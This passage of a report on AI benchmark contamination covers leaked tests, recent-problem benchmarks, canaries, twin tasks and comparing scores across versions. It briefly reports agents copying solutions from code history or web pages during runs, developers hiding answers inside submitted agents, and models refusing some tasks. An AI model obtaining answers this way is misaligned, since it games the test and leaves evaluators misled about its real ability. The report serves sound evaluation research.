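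Part of the disagreement is about what counts as reasoning. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions. But they argue that someone who truly understood a question would answer every version correctly, apart from rare slips, whereas the critics consider arithmetic a separate, mechanical skill. Even if Mirzadeh and colleagues are right about understanding, a drop caused by larger numbers is not evidence that a model memorised the originals. The best reading of the results is that some small models from 2024 did perform worse, for reasons that differed between models.

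In a second experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant clause to each question, and accuracy fell much more than in the first. One question mentioned that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and many models subtracted those five from the total. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95% to 63%, and every model did significantly worse, as ICLR Blogposts also reports.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions with added clauses were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. At first the drops were similar to those in 2024. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant, and on those questions the drops were 0 to 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

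This suggests that ambiguous wording caused much of the original effect. But a model chose which clauses to keep, so the filter may also have removed irrelevant clauses that were merely tempting. A second model kept 36% of the same clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, though the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

### Recent problems and restricted code

Another approach is to test a model on problems that appeared after its training data ends. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 programming problems from contests between May 2023 and May 2024 and recorded each one's date. It scores a model only on problems from after the model's training cutoff, or after the model's release if the cutoff is unknown.

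A DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onward, and GPT-4o did much worse on those published from November 2023 onward. These dates match the DeepSeek model's release and GPT-4o's stated training cutoff. The different dates are good evidence that both models had benefited from seeing older problems, because harder contests would normally have lowered both models' scores at the same time.

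The supply of fresh problems shrinks as cutoffs move forward. A model with a cutoff at the end of August 2023 could be tested on 349 of the 511 problems, and a current model on none of them. The method works only if someone keeps adding problems. *SWE-rebench* (2025) automates this for bug fixes and other changes in real software projects, and its benchmark has 294 tasks from 169 code repositories. It also warns that developers have tuned their agent programs on SWE-bench, a set of similar tasks that has been public since 2023. Fresh tasks in the same format don't remove that advantage.

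*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) uses code that AI companies have reason not to train on. Its public repositories have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which can require anyone who distributes software based on the code to release that software on the same terms. It also includes private repositories bought from startups. Each task needs a substantial change across several files, and people checked the tasks before release.

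A licence can discourage training on code, but it does not take the code off the web, and outsiders usually can't check what a model's training data contain. A licence also does not remove answers from the test environment, such as the code history from which some models copied solutions. Buying private code gives stronger protection, unless the code leaks or its owner shares it.

### Hidden tests that models overtook

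Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in late 2024 with hundreds of original, research-level problems from more than 70 mathematicians. In September 2025 the best score was GPT-5's 24.83%, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). The answers are hard to guess and a program can check them, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was sound.

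*Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of AI in mathematics, reports that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to nearly all of its private problems and solutions. Epoch AI held back 50 for independent testing, and both organisations said that a verbal agreement prevented OpenAI from training on the rest.

Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, began with 50 problems that professors and postdocs had designed as short research projects. Epoch AI thought that AI might not solve some of them for decades. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, from September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

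Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. This benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation consists of small games in which players must discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that its designers made the games unlike earlier ones because developers had begun producing training data specifically for the older ARC puzzles. Most AI systems had scored below 20% on those puzzles for five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

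| Benchmark | Date | Best reported score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | Original 50 problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | May 2026 | 48% | 48 of the original problems, no limit on model calls |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected set of 43 problems |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Score at release |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% | ARC Prize's standard agent program |
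| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 99.9% | Agent program with OpenAI's context-management features |

The May result comes from *AI co-mathematician* (2026), which describes an agent system for mathematical research. Epoch AI entered the problems and collected the answers itself, so the system's developers never saw them. Both September ARC-AGI-3 results are for GPT-6 Astra and from the same day, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation uses the 62.7% result for comparisons with other models.

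### Attributing a rise to ability

Part of such a rise can come from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's first review flagged about a third of problems across FrontierMath. If the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong answers, a perfect solver would have scored about 67%. The July 2025 score of 5% would then be 7.5% of the sound problems, so corrections can't explain the rise to 97.6%. They could explain much of the rise since May, because 23 correct answers would be 72% of the 32 sound problems. Running the older systems again on the corrected set would show how much of the rise came from corrections.

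The software around the model also matters, as the 37-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an untrained program that systematically explored each game in an early preview of ARC-AGI-3. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, far more than agents based on the best language models of the time. To attribute a higher score to a new model, evaluators have to run the old and new models in the same agent program with the same budget.

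A new model's higher score on a benchmark may come from exposure to the problems during training. The most convincing test would give both the old and new models the old problems and an equally hard set written after the new model's training. Suppose the old model scores 5% on both sets, and the new model scores 97% on the old problems and 90% on the new ones. Most of the gain must then be ability, since it also appears on problems that the new model can't have seen. The 7-point difference between the new model's scores might come from exposure, but with 40 new problems the standard error of the 90% is 4.7 points, so it might also be chance.

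A cheaper version of this test for FrontierMath would compare OpenAI's scores on the held-back problems with its scores on the rest. This would work only if the two sets are equally hard. Testing other companies' models on both sets could help check that.

Even on fresh problems, a model can succeed because it has practiced the same format. That practice produces a real ability, though perhaps a narrow one. A third set of problems that needs similar skills in an unfamiliar format would show how far the ability extends. The records of FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 show that keeping a task secret does not keep it hard, but without these comparisons they don't show how much of the rise in scores came from each cause.

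### What transfers to research tasks

Most of these experiments are too expensive to run at full scale with research tasks. An eight-hour task costs an estimated $5,688 (see the section on costs), so a research version of GSM1k with 1,205 tasks would cost about $6.9 million. Running 5,000 variants, as in GSM-Symbolic, would cost $180,000 in graphics-card time for each model.

A builder might have the resources for ten pairs of old and new tasks. Suppose the normalised scores of matched tasks typically differ by 0.3 for reasons unrelated to memory. The average difference over ten pairs would then have a standard error of about 0.09, so the experiment could reliably detect only drops of about 0.3 or more and would miss one as small as those on GSM1k. Repeating the runs makes each score more precise but does not make the tasks better matched.

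Small samples also need different statistics. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that the usual error bars are too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. If an agent passes all seven tasks in a suite, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, which an ICLR Blogposts article used for GSM8K, runs from about 65% to 100% for the same result.

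Checking that a variant is as hard as the original matters even more for research tasks than for arithmetic. Larger numbers made sums slightly harder, but changing the size of a dataset can change which training method is best. A builder should therefore measure the starting and reference solutions again for every variant. Programs such as DiscoGen can produce variants easily, but measuring both solutions still requires training runs for each one.

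Recording the date of each task is as useful in research as in programming, but far fewer new research tasks are available. LiveCodeBench gained hundreds of problems in a year from public contests, while Kirgis and colleagues had two unpublished papers. Having an outsider run the test also works for research with little change. It costs little, and it keeps the developer from seeing the tasks or adjusting the system to them if the outsider controls the machine and its logs.

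The continuous scale of research tasks is an advantage when models improve quickly. A FrontierMath score can't rise once a model solves every problem, but an agent can keep shortening a training run until it nears a physical limit. A research task can therefore still separate strong models after they have all beaten the reference solution. Even so, builders should expect models to reach a target that looks distant at release within a year, and should leave room for higher scores.

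## How tasks lose their novelty in use

A task is most novel before anyone has run it, because every run sends someone a copy and every published result gives developers a target. Rising scores don't prove that a task has leaked, because models also improve, as they did between FrontierMath's first and latest results. A builder therefore has to monitor the ways a task can leak and measure how much novelty it has lost.

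### How a task leaks

Suppose a task is to speed up the training of an image classifier, and its builder has kept it entirely private. On the first run, the agent program sends the instructions, the code and each attempted solution to the company that hosts the model, which may keep them in its logs.

Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, measured how often researchers exposed tests this way during ChatGPT's first year. In 90 of the 212 papers that tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, researchers used the ChatGPT website, and OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to train on what people typed there. These researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. Users could opt out, but Balloccu and colleagues found no evidence that any of these researchers had. The policy exempted data sent through OpenAI's API, the interface for programs, but some researchers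 were still using the website six months after the API's release.

These figures are for data OpenAI could have trained on, which may be much more than it did train on. Balloccu and colleagues doubt that a company could reliably filter it out, because researchers surround test items with instructions or change their wording.

Publishing the transcript of a successful run also publishes a working solution, but evaluators need transcripts to catch cheating. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* required them for every passing attempt after agents had found solutions online. Some people had also supplied answers to the agents they submitted. OB-1's developers had stored encrypted solutions inside their agent, and later apologised. Pilot's developers had uploaded each task's test files with their agent, which they called an accident. A task builder can show transcripts to auditors and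 publish them only after retiring the task.

Published descriptions and tests can end up in a later model's training data. Terminal-Bench's tests are public, although an agent doesn't receive them during a run. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro had learned them. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its description gives no vocal ranges. When they prompted the model to list its instructions, the list included all four ranges that the tests check.

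Vocal ranges are fairly standard, so one such match could be an informed guess. But on 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent test rules that it had not been given while it was working normally. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did this on 1 of 63. An automatic judge identified these cases, so some may be mistaken.

People who build or test a task can also sell similar ones to AI developers for training. Practice on some tasks in a family could raise scores on the rest, as with Spiesberger and colleagues' puzzles. An exclusive contract, which costs several times the usual price, can stop a seller from reselling the task, but the builder would have to define which similar tasks it also covers.

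Developers can fit an agent to a task without seeing its solution. Suppose ten versions of an agent are equally good in general, but their scores on one suite have a standard deviation of 4 points because the tasks happen to suit some versions better. The best of the ten will score about 6 points above the average. A developer who keeps that version will report those 6 points as progress, and anyone who repeats the test on the same tasks will see the same gain.

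Finally, someone who has never heard of the task may publish an idea that solves it. For example, a researcher might post a faster way to prepare images, which would give the classifier task a public solution. The builder can only search for such work regularly and record when it appeared, so that readers know which models could have trained on it.

| Route | What the builder can control | What the builder can't control |
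|---|---|---|
| Model providers' logs | Which provider and contract terms to use | What the provider does with its logs |
| Agent transcripts | Who may read the builder's copies | Copies that the agent's developer keeps |
| Descriptions and solutions | What the builder publishes | What other people post |
| Similar tasks sold for training | Contracts with the task's authors and testers | Similar tasks that other people invent |
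| Tuning against scores | The number of scored submissions and the detail of the feedback | Tuning on other tests of the same kind |
| Independent publication | How soon the builder notices | Whether and when it happens |

### Protections and their limits

Storing tasks privately is the easiest way to protect them, and METR required contributors to do so. Its call for tasks, *Bounty*, also told people to turn off ChatGPT's history and check that Copilot, a coding assistant, could not train on their data.

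These steps protect a task while people are building it, but not during the evaluation, when the agent's provider receives the same files. Providers also change their settings and terms, so a builder should check them before each round of tests. Running an open-weight model on the builder's own machines avoids the problem, but an evaluator who wants to test a closed model has to send the task to its provider.

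A request not to post solutions works only on people who read it and comply. It may become harder to enforce as the task becomes better known, because a paper about an agent's performance on the task can attract readers who want to solve it themselves.

A builder can password-protect shared files to keep their text from web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. A crawler can unpack an ordinary compressed file but usually won't enter a password. However, if the password is on the download page, an agent with web access can read it and open the files. Anyone who has unlocked the files can also post an unprotected copy.

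A marker string, often called a canary, is a long random code that the builder puts in every file of the task. Companies that prepare training data can search for the code and discard any document that contains it. This requires their cooperation, and it fails when someone copies the task without the code or describes the solution in a blog post. The marker can also be used to test a model. A model that can complete the code from its first half has almost certainly trained on a marked file, but failing the test doesn't rule out training on an unmarked copy.

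Goldie and colleagues plan a private version of DiscoBench, which would be better protected because developers could reach its unnamed datasets only through an interface. Developers could not have prepared a model for those datasets by name, and nobody could download the test labels from the benchmark's own files. But agents still need some data to experiment on, and their providers could log whatever the agents read. Developers could also practise on the public generator. If the interface accepts unlimited submissions, they could tune their agents to the hidden datasets without seeing them.

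Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faults in the tasks. Scale Labs combines private datasets, which are meant to prevent overfitting, with open ones that allow broader comparison. A builder of research tasks could do the same by publishing a few examples and keeping the rest private.

Blocking only the sites that host benchmarks during a run is less effective than cutting off the internet, because answers also appear on forums and educational sites. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of a sample of 100 questions from an older medical test. If a task needs web access, someone has to check the transcripts. The automatic detector that Wang and colleagues used found 83.3% of answer leaks in a set that people had also checked by hand.

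### Measuring the loss with twin tasks

A twin is an unreleased task that resembles a public one in type and difficulty. As in the test suggested for FrontierMath, an older and a newer model attempt both sets of tasks under the same conditions. The older model must have finished training before the public task's release, and the newer one after it. The builder then calculates

unexplained gain = (public after − public before) − (twin after − twin before).

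Suppose the average score rises from 40 to 70 on the public tasks and from 38 to 55 on the twins. The 17-point gain on the twins is an estimate of how much general progress raised the public score. The public score rose by 30 points, which leaves an unexplained gain of 30 − 17 = 13 points.

This calculation assumes that average scores on the public tasks and the twins would have risen by the same amount if the builder had kept all the tasks secret. A small difference in difficulty, such as the 2 points at the start of this example, mostly cancels out, but a large one does not, because a set with a starting score of 90 out of 100 has no room for a 17-point gain. Even if the two sets are equally hard, models may improve faster at one than the other if the sets require different skills, for example if the public tasks mostly require fast graphics-card code and the twins mostly require good choices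 of training data.

The best safeguard is to build the tasks in pairs and toss a coin to decide which task in each pair to publish. The builder can then compare the difficulty of the published and unpublished sets by measuring their starting and reference solutions and having people attempt both sets.

To test whether stronger models improve equally on the public tasks and their twins, the builder needs a weaker and a stronger model that both finished training before the release. If the stronger model scores 20 points higher than the weaker one on the public tasks and 19 points higher on the twins, the sets are well matched. If the differences are 20 and 12 points, progress raises scores more on the public tasks even without exposure, and a later unexplained gain of 13 points would be weak evidence of a leak.

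Small suites make the result uncertain. Suppose the change in score from one model to the next has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. With 20 public tasks and 20 twins, the standard error of the unexplained gain is about 6.3 points if the changes are independent, so a gain of 13 points would be just over two standard errors. With ten of each, the standard error would be 8.9 points, and the same gain could easily be due to chance. At the earlier estimate of $5,688 each, 20 eight-hour twins would cost about $114,000. Closely matched pairs would reduce the uncertainty because their scores would tend to change together.

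But a leaked method may work on a close twin as well as on the public task. Both scores then rise, and the calculation counts part of the leak's effect as general progress. Suppose 5 points of the twins' 17-point gain came from a leaked method. General progress would then explain only 12 points, and exposure would account for 18 points of the public tasks' gain instead of 13. A builder can check for this by making some twins that need a different method, although these will be harder to match for difficulty.

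Twins also lose their novelty when an evaluator runs them, because the model provider receives them. It is better to run them only occasionally, perhaps a few from the collection each time, and to keep their results off public leaderboards.

The closest published comparison uses coding tasks. To build the MaxxBench benchmark, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, and updated the tests to match. Qin and colleagues ran two models on both the original and changed tasks.

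| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Qin and colleagues take these drops as a sign that the models may have overfitted to the original tasks. But the changed tasks may simply be harder, and the experiment has no baseline from models that could not have overfitted to the originals. Running models that predate DeepSWE on both versions would help settle this.

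Remembering a task can also lower a model's score on a changed version of it. Qin and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers edited a Terminal-Bench file so that it contradicted one of the hidden test rules. Kimi K3.1 kept applying the old rule. A model that remembers the original task may therefore do worse on a close variant than an equally able model that has seen neither. Its drop in score from the original to the variant would then exaggerate how much memory had helped on the original.

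A builder without twins can look for direct evidence of memorisation. Qin and colleagues gave four base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, a few solved examples and a question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with the official solutions, one of which included a spelling mistake from the original.

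Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average score was 85.17, the highest of the four. When Qin and colleagues marked every recited item as wrong, the score fell to 68.55, the lowest. This correction can lower the score too much, because the model might have solved some of those problems without having memorized them, or too little, because it misses anything the model memorized but doesn't recite word for word. Twins avoid both problems, but recitation is stronger proof that particular text was in the training data.

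### What to do with a spent task

A builder who finds that a task has leaked can often reuse part of it. The choice depends on what has become public.

| Choice | When it is suitable | What may still be exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Change the parameters | Only a particular answer has leaked | The method that produced the answer |
| Replace the data | The labels or facts about the dataset have leaked | Methods that suit any data of that kind |
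| Tighten the constraint | The leaked solution breaks the new limit | Parts of the solution that still fit within it |
| Use the task for training or practice | The task still teaches something or helps developers test their software | Related tasks that are still secret |
| Retire the task | The leaked solution survives every affordable change, or the task no longer separates agents | Related tasks that use the same method |

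If the leaked solution to the classifier task prepares every image once and keeps the results in memory, changing the image size would hardly affect it. Reducing the available memory might stop it from working, but an agent could store the images more compactly. Before releasing a revised task, the builder should therefore try the leaked solution on it, as with any changed objective.

Repeating the rule-comprehension check after a change can also show whether an agent is still following the old task's rules.

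If a builder releases a leaked task for training while still using its twins, developers who train on it may also raise their agents' scores on the twins. The builder should therefore replace the twins at the same time, or at least stop treating them as unexposed. A leaked task can still be informative when an agent fails it, because failing when a solution is public is stronger evidence of a weakness than failing when none is.

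Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks and repaired 19. Of the removed tasks, two had public solutions, and two were saturated, meaning every model in the latest generation solved them in all five attempts. Models refused to attempt another two, and the last two had unresolved faults or compatibility problems. A saturated task and a leaked one can look the same in a table of scores, so a builder should check for leaks before concluding that models have mastered a task.

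Evaluators sometimes abandon a whole benchmark. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it 18 months later because of faulty tests and leaks into training data (OpenAI, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of it was broken. A replacement benchmark therefore needs as much testing as a new task.

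### Comparing scores across versions

Reusing an old task makes later scores hard to interpret because newer models may have seen it. But scores on a replacement task can't be compared directly with scores on the original. If agents average 50% on one year's tasks and 60% on new tasks the next year, the 10-point rise could understate their improvement because the new tasks are harder, or reflect no improvement because they are easier.

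Users can see from Terminal-Bench's version numbers which old results they can keep. When the first number changes, evaluators must run the agents again because the tasks or the agents' resources have changed. When the second changes, they only need to rescore the old submissions. When the third changes, for example after a correction to the documentation, the old scores remain valid. Version 4.0 gave agents eight hours for every task and removed some tasks, so it required new runs. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks from scientists' own work, is also meant to change as AI systems improve.

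Builders can compare versions of a task suite if the versions share some tasks. Suppose a builder keeps ten of a suite's 20 tasks and replaces the other ten. The table gives invented average scores for an agent from each year.

| Agent | Ten kept tasks | Ten removed tasks | Ten new tasks | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 45 | 55 | Not run | 50, on the first version |
| New agent | 65 | Not run | 55 | 60, on the second version |

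The published averages differ by 10 points, but the agents' scores on the kept tasks differ by 20, so the new tasks are probably harder than the ones they replaced. To check, the builder can run the old agent on the new tasks. If it scores 35 there, its average on the second version is 40, which confirms the 20-point gain.

That extra run also tests whether the kept tasks have leaked. In this example, the new agent leads by 20 points on both the kept and the new tasks, so there is no sign of a leak. If it had scored 75 on the kept tasks, it would have led by 30 points there, leaving 10 points unexplained. This comparison uses the new tasks as twins of the kept ones, and it again assumes that progress would raise scores equally on both groups.

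Companies withdraw old models, so this comparison may become impossible for a closed model. The builder can instead keep a copy of an open-weight model and its agent program, and run them unchanged on every new version. Without web access, the model can't learn from later leaks. A very weak model would be less useful, because it might score zero on every new task, and the builder couldn't then compare their difficulty.

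Linking errors add up when a builder compares versions that share no tasks. If linking each version to the next has an independent standard error of 3 points, a comparison across four updates has a standard error of √4 × 3 = 6 points. Keeping a few private tasks in every version would allow a direct comparison between the first and the last. Those tasks would also become the most exposed, so the builder would have to run them rarely and check them against newly written, closely matched tasks.
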